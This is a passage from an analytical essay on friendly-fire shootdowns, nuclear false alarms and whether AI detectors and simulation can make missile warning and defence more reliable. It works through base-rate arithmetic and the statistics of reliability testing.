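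Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the Patriot's radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. That would make the two friendly aircraft 18 per cent of the eleven targets shot down. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure for the two shootdowns' share of engagements and calls it unacceptable.

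A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, examined all three incidents. It concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that the Army could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, according to SpaceNews. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the task force called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The incidents therefore did not teach people the cause, which they already knew but had not fixed.

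Part of the trouble may have come from an earlier lesson. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, during which Patriot officers had lost some of their skill at keeping track of all the aircraft around them. Those 12 years began in 1991, the year of the Scud attacks. The Army had reasonably concluded that Patriot crews must be good at stopping ballistic missiles, but it seems to have prepared them less well for operating among many friendly aircraft.

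The same kind of failure happened at sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was preparing to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after a mission against the Houthis in Yemen. The cruiser's crew was expecting missiles and, according to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), mistook the jet for one fired by the Houthis. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, concluded that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information available to him, and criticised how little the cruiser had trained with the rest of the carrier's group.

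### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In its first statement, Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake but did not specify the weapon (Jennings, 2026, *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*).

Many people suspected a Patriot. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine described this as the general consensus and presented the incident as a warning about AI in weapons. By then, sources had already told reporters that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that suspicion had moved to at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites *Wall Street Journal* sources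 who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace.

In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had flown two old F-5 fighters to bomb an American base in Kuwait, and that their raid had caused the confusion. They had a motive to claim credit. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, noted that nobody had yet corroborated the account of a single Kuwaiti jet either. The latest official word seems to be Congressional Research Service data from September, which counts all three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. That settles which side fired, but nobody appears to have published an official explanation of why.

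If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the incident is better evidence that human control doesn't prevent misidentification than that automated weapons are dangerous. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's transponder and then, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by eye. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. But Kuwaiti forces were on edge, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. People who have just failed to stop an attack have a strong reason to fire sooner at the next thing they see.

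It happened again on 4 December 2026, when an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that Central Command's preliminary investigation attributed the shootdown to "incorrect targeting" and that a full investigation is continuing. The *New York Times* had earlier reported that another fighter might have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian missile, according to Report's *CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит в результате ошибочной атаки* (2026). If so, this was the same mistake that killed the Tornado's crew 23 years earlier. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, adds that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

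### What AI could have changed

AI would probably have made little difference to the NORAD alarms. Separate computers were the right remedy for the first alarm. In June 1980, officers needed only to compare NORAD's message with the sensors' own data, and they did so within minutes. Sankaran's proposed program, which would look for reasons to think an alarm false, would have had strong evidence to use that night, but the officers found the same evidence without it.

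Dhahran is a better case for AI. A modern language model could plausibly have found the places in the Patriot's code where programmers had forgotten to insert the new time conversion. If it had done so before the war, the slow delivery of the correction would not have mattered. The model could also have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data, though anyone could have done that by hand. Once the fighting had started, the battery most needed a message telling it to restart the system every few hours.

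Whether a classifier would have saved the Tornado depends largely on what data it would have had. With a list of Iraq's missiles, the published route for returning aircraft and the day's flight schedule, a good classifier would probably have rated a British jet as much more likely than an anti-radiation missile. But the battery lacked the equipment to receive a full picture of the airspace. A classifier with only the radar track and the lack of a transponder reply would have been in roughly the same position as the crew. It might still have done better than the Patriot's broad criteria, but the British board thought those criteria should have been tighter, and tightening them did not require AI.

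The *Gettysburg* was part of the same group as the carrier, so information about returning jets should have been available to it. Software that showed the carrier's landing schedule beside each radar track might well have prevented that shootdown. It is too early to say whether better software would have prevented the Kuwait incident. A system that recognised the shape of an F-15E could have stopped the pilot from firing, but if he skipped the checks that already existed, he might have skipped that one too.

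AI is most promising where someone had the necessary information but failed to use it. It would help much less where the information never arrived, or where an organisation understood a problem but didn't fix it.

### Do organisations learn from rare events?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces to compare two schools of thought. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, while other researchers had found organisations that run dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. Sagan concluded that Perrow's view explained the history better. The forces had never had an accidental nuclear war or detonation, which seemed to support the more optimistic school, but he found many more close calls than he had expected.

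Test data contributed to one of these close calls years before it caused the far larger false alarm of November 1979. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating an attack from Cuba had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two.

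Sagan gives several reasons why organisations learn less than they should. The evidence from an accident is often ambiguous, so people can draw the lesson that suits them. Leaders tend to blame the operators, because blaming the design would mean blaming themselves. Operators who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes. Secrecy also prevents units from learning from one another. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, for example, stayed secret until after the Cold War, so warning centres in other countries could not learn from it at the time.

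Parts of the record fit this description well. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false warnings from computer errors before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. The senators also judged that in June "the total system worked properly", because people had caught the computer's mistake. That is a fair point, but Sagan worries about this kind of conclusion because it treats a failure as evidence of safety. The senators did add that there was no guarantee against future false alerts.

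A recent example is the Army's review of the drone attack that killed the six soldiers in Kuwait, described in the Associated Press report *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026). Radar did not detect the drone, and about 20 minutes before it struck, an announcement told the soldiers that it was safe to leave their bunkers. The review concludes that the Army made every effort to prevent the deaths, although some soldiers testified about shortcomings at the site. More than 50 of the review's nearly 400 pages are completely blacked out, and the readable parts offer little advice on preventing another such attack.

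The optimists also have good evidence. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found constant training, overlapping checks, junior staff with the authority to stop an operation, and people who reported their own mistakes without fear. In one often-told case, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* admitted to losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent planes already in the air to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

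A carrier may launch and land aircraft a hundred times in a day, so its crew quickly finds out whether a procedure works. Early-warning crews get only part of this feedback. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in 18 months at which officers evaluated a possible threat to North America, along with 3,703 routine ones. American crews therefore had plenty of practice at recognising false alarms, but none at recognising a real attack, because there had never been one. This worried the senators, who asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of bad data.

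*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes how organisations can learn when they have little experience to draw on. They can examine a rare event in great detail and from several points of view, study near misses, and imagine how an event might have gone differently. The June 1980 alarm shows how imagining a variation can help people prepare for a failure before it happens. Suppose the bad chip had been in a computer that prepared the numbers for every command post, and every post had received the same believable count. Two of the officers' three reasons for doubt would have disappeared, leaving only the lack of any warning from the satellites and radars.

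But March and his colleagues also point out that a near miss supports two opposite conclusions, that disaster was close and that the safeguards held. They warn too that people in an organisation can agree on a lesson that is wrong. The emphasis on ballistic missiles after 1991 looks like an example. It was a widely shared response to a real war, but it left Patriot crews less ready for the next war.

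Sagan's pessimism seems too strong for narrow technical faults. Engineers found the causes at NORAD and Dhahran, and the repairs appear to have worked. It helped that outsiders checked, since the auditors and senators had no reason to protect NORAD, and the British board was investigating an American weapon that had killed British airmen. His pessimism seems to fit the record much better on larger problems, such as replacing old computers or fixing identification equipment that everyone knew was poor.

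### Which repairs lasted

Three faults seem to have been repaired for good: the mixing of test data with live warnings at NORAD, the filler message that could turn into an attack report, and the Patriot's inconsistent clock. In each case one organisation controlled everything that caused the fault, so its engineers could change the equipment and check the result without outside cooperation, and no enemy was trying to bring the fault back.

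Other faults kept producing related failures. False events continued at NORAD after the 1980 repairs, and the Hawaiian agency mistook a drill for an attack. Misidentification of friendly aircraft has the worst record, with shootdowns on two days in 2003, one in 2024 and two in 2026. To prevent it, a force needs working transponders, current codes, reliable communications and sensible flight routes, often across several services or countries, while an enemy sends drones and missiles through the same airspace. A better transponder warning in every British Tornado would not make a Kuwaiti pilot or an American cruiser's crew less likely to fire on the wrong aircraft.

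An advocate could reply that these failures might still have become rarer, and possibly they have. We can't tell much from five incidents in 23 years without knowing how many friendly aircraft flew safely within range of armed crews. The 18 per cent figure from 2003 is only the share of Patriot firings that were aimed at friendly aircraft. To show improvement, the Pentagon would need to publish the number of mistaken engagements alongside the number of friendly flights within range, for each war and each type of weapon.

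## How much a more accurate AI detector reduces false alarms

Few of the incidents so far involved AI, so we cannot tell from them whether AI makes fewer errors than the people and older programs it assists. The claim that it does is half of the fourth premise of the refinement argument. To test it, we need to know both how often a detector is wrong and how likely an alarm is to be real.

### Thresholds and better detectors

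A detector scores each observation and reports an attack if the score passes a threshold. The score might be the brightness of a spot in an infrared image, or a classifier's estimate of how closely a track resembles a missile's. Because measurements are noisy, harmless scenes sometimes score high and real missiles sometimes score low.

A simple model represents the detector's scores as two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless scenes and one for real attacks. The standard deviation measures the width, and about two-thirds of the scores on each curve lie within one standard deviation of its peak. The further apart the peaks are, the better the detector can tell an attack from a harmless scene.

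To get one false alarm in a million looks, engineers must set the threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the harmless peak. If the attack peak is 6 standard deviations above the harmless one, the detector catches about 89 per cent of real attacks. A separation of 7 raises this to about 98.8 per cent, and a separation of 8 to about 99.94 per cent. The table adds a lower and a higher threshold:

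| Separation (standard deviations) | Attacks caught at 1 false alarm in 1,000 looks | At 1 in a million | At 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 89% | 50% |
| 7 | 99.995% | 98.8% | 84% |
| 8 | over 99.999% | 99.94% | 97.7% |

Each row describes one detector. Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. A better detector can reduce both. For example, a detector with a separation of 8, set to give one false alarm in a billion looks, misses fewer attacks than a detector with a separation of 6, set to give one in a million.

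A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it. Engineers who use sensors to find damage in structures have the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) allows methods to be compared only at equal false-alarm rates, because otherwise someone could make a detector look better just by lowering its threshold.

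This model is encouraging for advocates. Engineers would need to increase the separation only from 6 to about 6.9 to cut false alarms a hundredfold and still catch 89 per cent of attacks. A bell curve falls so steeply that a slightly higher threshold excludes nearly all of the harmless scenes that would otherwise trigger alarms.

Real false alarms may not fall so steeply. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates the signals an infrared sensor in high orbit would receive from various objects, with the threshold set for one false alarm in a million. The body of an SR-71, a fast American spy plane, would give a signal 7.8 times the noise, and the sensor would detect it 99.89 per cent of the time. The plume of an intercontinental missile would give a signal 780,000 times the noise, so random noise in the sensor could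 hardly be mistaken for it.

The more worrying false alarms probably come from real light or heat, like the flash that the Soviet satellite measured in 1983. *From Points to Targets* (Zhou, Yue and Zhang, 2026) notes that bright edges and reflections can resemble targets in infrared images. These need not follow the bell curve of sensor noise, so we have to count them to find out how often they cross the threshold.

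### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a detector checks for an attack once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and gives a false alarm on one check in a million. It will raise about 0.53 false alarms a year, or roughly one every two years. Suppose too that the chance of a real attack in any year is 0.1 per cent, and that the detector would always catch it. These figures are all assumptions, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

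The chance that an alarm is real is the expected number of real alarms divided by the expected number of all alarms:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.5256) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

Even though the detector is right 999,999 times in a million, it produces far more false alarms than real ones because attacks have a very low base rate, meaning that harmless looks vastly outnumber them. On the same assumptions, a program that always reported "no attack" would be wrong on only one look in about 526 million. It would be much more accurate than the detector but useless, because it would miss every attack.

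Here is what happens to the example as the detector improves:

| False alarms per look | Average time between false alarms | Chance of at least one in 50 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 years | almost certain | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 190 years | 23% | 16% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,900 years | 3% | 66% |

The advocates are right that the hundredfold improvement would be a large gain. Each false alarm is a chance for a tired officer or a frightened president to make a terrible mistake, and leaders would probably face none in 50 years, compared with about 26 with the original detector.

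But about five in six alarms would still be false. Even after a thousandfold improvement, about one in three would be. Leaders would have good reason to take these alarms more seriously than the old ones, since each is more likely to be real, but they might trust them more than the figures justify. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a warning program will correctly report "no attack" so often that operators come to think it more accurate than it is. If false alarms came 190 years apart, most crews would never see one.

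If leaders trust a more accurate detector more, they may be more likely to act on its false alarms, which could cancel much of its benefit. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that leaders would respond to one false alarm in 10,000 by launching nuclear weapons. If false alarms became a hundred times rarer but leaders launched after one in 100 of them, the risk of a mistaken launch would be the same as before. If leaders' behaviour changed by less than that, the risk would fall.

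The example also leaves out false alarms that do not come from the detector, such as those caused by test data and a faulty chip at NORAD. If such faults caused one false alarm every 20 years, a thousandfold better detector would not prevent them. Once they are counted, only about 2 per cent of alarms with that detector would be real, instead of 66 per cent. After a certain point, engineers would gain more by improving the rest of the system, including ways to check one sensor against another.

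### The same alarm in a crisis

Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack within the week is 1 per cent. The original detector takes 10,080 looks in a week and has about a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. An alarm that week is therefore about 50 per cent likely to be real. In an ordinary year, an alarm from the same detector is only 0.2 per cent likely to be real, because an attack is much less likely.

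A president therefore cannot work out the probability that an attack is under way from sensor data alone. Someone must also use intelligence and political judgement to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm, and that estimate may be badly wrong. If leaders put the chance of an attack that week at 1 per cent when it was really 0.1 per cent, they would think the alarm was 50 per cent likely to be real when the true figure was about 9 per cent.

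A better detector makes this mistake matter less. If the error rate were a hundred times lower, an alarm would be 99 per cent likely to be real when the chance of an attack was 1 per cent, and 91 per cent likely when it was 0.1 per cent. This seems to be a real advantage in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to misjudge their opponent. However, it assumes that the error rate stays the same. A crisis may bring more missile tests, more military exercises or enemy attempts to deceive the sensors, and any of these could cause more false alarms just when leaders are most ready to believe them.

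### What the Space Force has measured

The best public figures on AI in missile warning come from a US Space Force project to filter out false tracks. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. If both figures are right, only about five a month are real. Operators normally reject the false ones long before anyone calls the president, so these are not false alarms in the sense of a reported attack.

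The software classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because the trial used tracks from working satellites. An operator who now has to examine 1,200 false events for each real one would examine about 240.

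Operators would still see far more false events than real ones. An 80 per cent cut is a fivefold improvement, much smaller than the hundredfold improvement in the example. If it applied equally to reported attacks, it would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 0.2 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The contractor's web page, Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, reports a 70 per cent reduction, which would leave about 360 false events for each real one.

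The perfect record on real events is also less conclusive than it sounds. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the proportion was the same as in daily operations, only about 83 were, and a program that misses 3.5 per cent of real events on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 83 right. The engineers may well have included many more real tracks, which would make the result stronger. Either way, the real events were launches of some kind, and none was a nuclear attack on the United States.

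It is also unclear whether operators would still see a track that the program rejects. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the trade publication C4ISRNET that the program would flag a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Hiding the track would save more work, but then nobody could notice if the program had rejected a real missile.

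Stengel also explained that the problem keeps growing because more sensitive sensors pick up more false tracks. Some of the software's benefit will therefore go towards offsetting the extra false tracks from the new satellites. Operators could end up with as many false tracks as before, but they would presumably be better at spotting faint missiles.

The Space Force planned to put the filter into service in early 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. In September 2025 a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software called FORGE, which Space Operations Command credits with making missile warning faster and more accurate. The American warning system's error rates in use are secret, so outsiders can't check that claim.

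### What researchers have measured

Academic researchers publish many error rates, mostly for easier or different tasks. In *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 papers, 320 of them from 2026, on finding objects that fill only a few pixels of an infrared image. They say the field lacks a single large, realistic dataset and its usual tests do not properly measure how difficult the images are. A program can therefore score well because the images were easy.

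A detector's false alarm rate can depend heavily on the images used to test it. *MDAFNet* (2026) reports that a neural network called RDIAN detected between 93 and 100 per cent of the targets in three datasets, but its false alarms varied from about 12 per million pixels on one dataset to 117 per million on another. Testing it only on the first dataset would have underestimated its false alarm rate on the second by a factor of about ten.

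The units of these rates are also easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues tested their detector at a limit of 20 false pixels per million. If a satellite took one million-pixel image a minute, that limit would allow more than 10 million false pixels a year. Later processing would remove most of them, for example by checking whether a bright spot moves like a missile, so the pixel rate alone is not enough to work out how often such a system would report a false attack.

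Zhou and colleagues train their detector in a way that resembles the refinement argument on a small scale. During training, the program picks out the background pixels that it currently scores as most like targets, and adjusts itself to score them lower. This works because the researchers have marked the true targets. An early-warning crew rarely has such complete labels, though it can at least label an alarm as false after no missile has landed.

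AI does not always beat older methods, even in simulation. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compared a neural network with a conventional radar detector that adjusts its threshold to the surrounding noise, holding both to a limit of one false alarm in 1,000. With the basic training data, the network did worse. After more varied examples were added, including some with no target, it did clearly better overall, but the conventional detector still found more of the weak echoes. If an enemy could make a warhead reflect less radar, the network might therefore be more likely to miss it.

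Published tests of telling warheads from decoys tend to use simulated objects too:

- *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* used simulated radar echoes from cones, cylinders and a combination of the two.
- *Classification and Recognition Method of Non-Cooperative Objects Based on Deep Learning* reports 100 per cent accuracy both in simulation and in a laboratory. The simulated objects were a spinning cube, a cone and an ellipsoid, which are much easier to tell apart than a warhead and a decoy built to resemble it.
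- Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals*, modelled one warhead and six decoys. Each decoy starts with a velocity at least 80 metres per second different from the warhead's. An attacker could release decoys much more gently, so that they stayed close to the warhead.

The sensor limits what any of these programs could do in practice. The United States built its Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska partly to pick out warheads, but chose S-band frequencies instead of the higher X-band to save money. Wright notes that X-band could distinguish details about three times finer along the radar's line of sight, and that experts usually consider it necessary for picking out warheads. Better software may extract more information from the Alaskan radar's data, but it cannot recover details the radar didn't measure.

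### A study that assumes its answer

Rahman (2025), *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence*, in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, compares missile defence with and without AI using only constructed data. Rahman chose the error rates for two imaginary systems, simulated them and ran statistical tests on the output. The article concludes that AI detects missiles faster, raises fewer false alarms and intercepts more missiles, but because the data are constructed, this is not the direct comparison that advocates need.

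The chosen rates do not support the conclusion about false alarms. Rahman assumes that the AI system wrongly identifies a harmless object as a threat 50 per cent of the time and the traditional system only 15 per cent, on the grounds that AI would be more sensitive. Rahman then reports a much lower false-alarm rate for the AI system. A summary table also swaps the labels for false alarms and missed threats. The simulation may have used different numbers from those in the article, but a reader cannot tell.

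Other assumptions contradict each other. Rahman assumes that the AI system is right 90 per cent of the time, but also that it misses 20 per cent of real threats and misjudges half of harmless objects. With those error rates, it could be right at most 80 per cent of the time, whatever mix of objects it met. Rahman assumes that the traditional system is right 70 per cent of the time, but also that it misses 10 per cent of threats and misjudges 15 per cent of harmless objects. Those error rates would make it right at least 85 per cent of the time, and so more accurate than the AI system.

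The statistical tests give tiny p-values, including one of about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ for false alarms. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were the same. These p-values show only that the simulation produced different results for the two systems, and Rahman could have made them smaller by running the simulation more times.

The simulated mass attack has the same flaw. Rahman gave the AI system an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile and the traditional system a 50 per cent chance, then used random numbers to simulate 100 missiles against each. The AI system stopped 70 and the traditional one 55. A simulation like this could be informative if its error rates came from measurements, such as those from the Space Force's trial on real and false tracks.

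## What simulation can and cannot show

Engineers have no real nuclear missile attack to study, so they have to simulate one. The third premise of the refinement argument is that simulation exposes faults before an incident does. Anyone who wants to rely on the defence also needs simulation to show how often it would still fail, which is harder than exposing faults.

### The arithmetic of testing

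Suppose a system fails at random in a fraction p of trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3/n, it would complete n trials without a failure less than one time in 20. Thirty trials without a failure therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 10 per cent. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

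Long-range interceptors have nothing like that record. Ground-based Midcourse Defense has attempted only about 20 intercepts since 1999, and many of them missed. Even 20 hits in a row would have left the upper limit on its failure rate at about 14 per cent. At one live intercept attempt a month, 3,000 trials would take 250 years. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the annual report from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists 22 missile defence tests and exercises in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. None was a live intercept by Ground-based Midcourse Defense. The closest was a June 2025 test in which the Long Range Discrimination Radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and the interceptor system then simulated firing at it.

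False alarms are easier to study, because every minute without an attack is a trial. If the detector in the earlier example ran for a year without a false alarm, engineers could conclude that its false alarm rate was below about 6 in a million looks, which could still mean three false alarms a year. To show with the same confidence that false alarms average less than one a century, they would need 300 years without one.

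Replaying old recordings through new software saves some of that time. If the software raised no false alarms on 30 years of recordings, the limit would fall to one a decade, assuming the next decade resembled the last three. Recordings help much less with missed attacks, since none of them contains a nuclear attack.

### Why testing alone runs out

Some machines must fail far less often than one time in 1,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. A test of one copy would be expected to run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten that to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

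Engineers can sometimes test a system faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that how much this helps depends on how often the system receives an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that handles one input a month needs 16 days.

An attack is a very rare input, so an advocate could argue that missile defence is an easy case for testing. This is partly right, because engineers could test a single choice, such as which interceptor to fire at a given missile, millions of times in a few days. But warning software processes sensor data continuously, and its past inputs can affect what it does next. A million tests that each restarted the system would have missed the Patriot's clock error, which grew as the system ran. Butler and Finelli add that someone must decide whether each answer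 was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long period without failure should lead us to expect. For an observer who starts with no idea how reliable the system is, the chance of a further time t without failure, after a time T without one, is:

T ÷ (T + t).

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten years without one is therefore only 50 per cent, and the chance of another 50 years is about 17 per cent. An observer can expect more only with strong reasons for confidence, such as the record of very similar systems. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has even odds of running for a million must more or less have believed that before the test began.

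Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from finding and fixing faults. In test data from one command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up first, and the rarer ones take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

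Early repairs bring large gains because they remove the faults most likely to cause trouble, which supports part of the refinement argument. The gains then shrink because the remaining faults are less likely to do so. Each repair also needs fresh testing, since it may introduce a new fault, as the partial correction to the Patriot's clock did.

All these calculations depend on the test cases being a fair sample of real use. An airline can record ordinary flights and test new software on the recordings, but nobody can draw a fair sample of nuclear attacks. The people who write the test cases therefore have to decide what an attack would look like.

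### Three ways to simulate an attack

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, acknowledges that engineers can now run huge numbers of tests on programs that imitate the real computer. The main doubt is then about the test set-up, including whether the program that checks the results does so correctly.

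In an **all-digital simulation**, everything is software, including the missiles, radars and interceptors. Engineers can add missiles or change the shape of a decoy and run the attack again overnight. In September 2025 the Missile Defense Agency, which develops most of these American systems, delivered results from such a simulation of the Aegis system's defence against missiles near the end of their flight. This kind of simulation could show that a rule for assigning interceptors works against five missiles and breaks down against 50, but it could not show the effect of a decoy that nobody had thought to include.

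Engineers can also feed artificial signals to real equipment, which they call **hardware-in-the-loop** testing. The computers and software are those that would be used in a war, but the missiles exist only as data. This is a good way to find faults in the connections between systems, such as one computer sending a message that another cannot read. In August 2025 the agency ran a test of this kind that focused on new functions of the Long Range Discrimination Radar. If the artificial signals reach the live warning network, they can cause a false alarm like the one at NORAD in 1979.

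A **live exercise** uses real sensors and crews against real objects. During a NATO exercise in May 2025, two Aegis destroyers detected, tracked and fired at ballistic missile targets. Live exercises can expose problems that nobody modelled, such as an unexpected reflection or a fault in an antenna. But they are expensive and usually involve only a few targets, each a stand-in for whatever an enemy would launch.

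In a sensible programme, engineers search thousands of situations in software, try the worst ones on real equipment, and save live tests for checking the assumptions that matter most.

### Validation and accreditation

Validation means checking a simulation against measurements of what it represents. To validate a model of how a warhead reflects radar, for example, engineers launch a target, record its echoes, simulate the same flight and compare the results. If the simulated echoes are too strong, they correct the model. They should then compare the model with a different flight, because it will match the data used to correct it.

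Accreditation is an official finding that a simulation is good enough for a stated use. The use matters because a crude model of a missile may be adequate for checking that a radar's data reach the right command post but useless for estimating how often a decoy would fool the radar. DOT&E wants independent accreditation, presumably because the people who built a model have a reason to find it good enough.

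Live tests are much more useful than the 3/n formula implies, because engineers can also use them to validate a model. Twenty launches are too few to establish a low failure rate, but each one provides many measurements to check the model against. Engineers can then use the checked model to simulate a million attacks. This is the best argument for premise 3, and engineers in other fields use the same method to design things they cannot test fully.

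A model's agreement with test measurements is weaker evidence of its accuracy in situations outside the range of those measurements. If a model matches 20 launches of a target with simple decoys, that is only limited evidence that it will match a missile with much better decoys.

### A million perfect attacks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a defence gets through a million simulated attacks without failing. If the model is right, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in a million. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model omits something decisive, such as a new way of jamming radars, and that the defence would then fail in half of all real attacks. The chance of failure in a real attack is at most:

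0.9 × 0.000003 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent.

That is about 17,000 times the limit the simulation seemed to establish. Almost all the risk comes from the possible omission, so running a billion simulated attacks would still leave the risk at 5 per cent. To reduce it to 1 in 1,000, engineers would have to be 99.8 per cent sure that the model omitted nothing decisive.

A few realistic live tests would help far more than another million simulated ones. If the model omitted something decisive and the live tests included it, the defence would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests in a row. Five successes would therefore cut the chance of such an omission from 10 per cent to about 0.35 per cent, and the chance of failure in a real attack from 5 per cent to about 0.17 per cent.

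However, the live tests are useful only if they include whatever the model left out. If the test range could not reproduce the new jamming, the defence would pass all five tests whether or not the model was right. The risk would still be 5 per cent, although those involved would probably feel much more confident.

An advocate can fairly ask where the 10 per cent comes from. Nobody knows the right figure for any real system, and it could be much lower for a well-understood radar or much higher for an enemy's secret decoys. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers should still state such doubts as probabilities, so that others can examine and dispute them. Quoting only the 3 in a million would imply that the model was certainly right.

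### What the Pentagon's testers found

The best public evidence on the American models is DOT&E's chapter for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026. It is fairly favourable about Ground-based Midcourse Defense overall, concluding that the system has shown it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures when all the supporting sensors are available. The American Physical Society's study group was more pessimistic, but it considered realistic threats, which may include more than simple countermeasures.

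DOT&E is less satisfied with the models. Its main concern, which it has raised every year since fiscal 2021, is that adversaries develop new missiles faster than the agency develops targets and simulated missiles to represent them. This is the omission in the worked example. It is happening because an adversary can change a missile without telling anyone, and American engineers then have to find out about the change, model it and check the model.

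As a partial remedy, DOT&E suggests systematically varying the features of a simulated missile instead of copying one known design. Engineers might try decoys with a wide range of sizes, speeds and temperatures to find out where the defence begins to fail. They would not need to guess exactly what an enemy had built, as long as the real missile fell within the range they tried. This seems a good idea, though it would not help against a kind of countermeasure nobody had imagined.

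Accreditation has improved. Independent reviewers are accrediting the agency's models faster than before, but important gaps remain:

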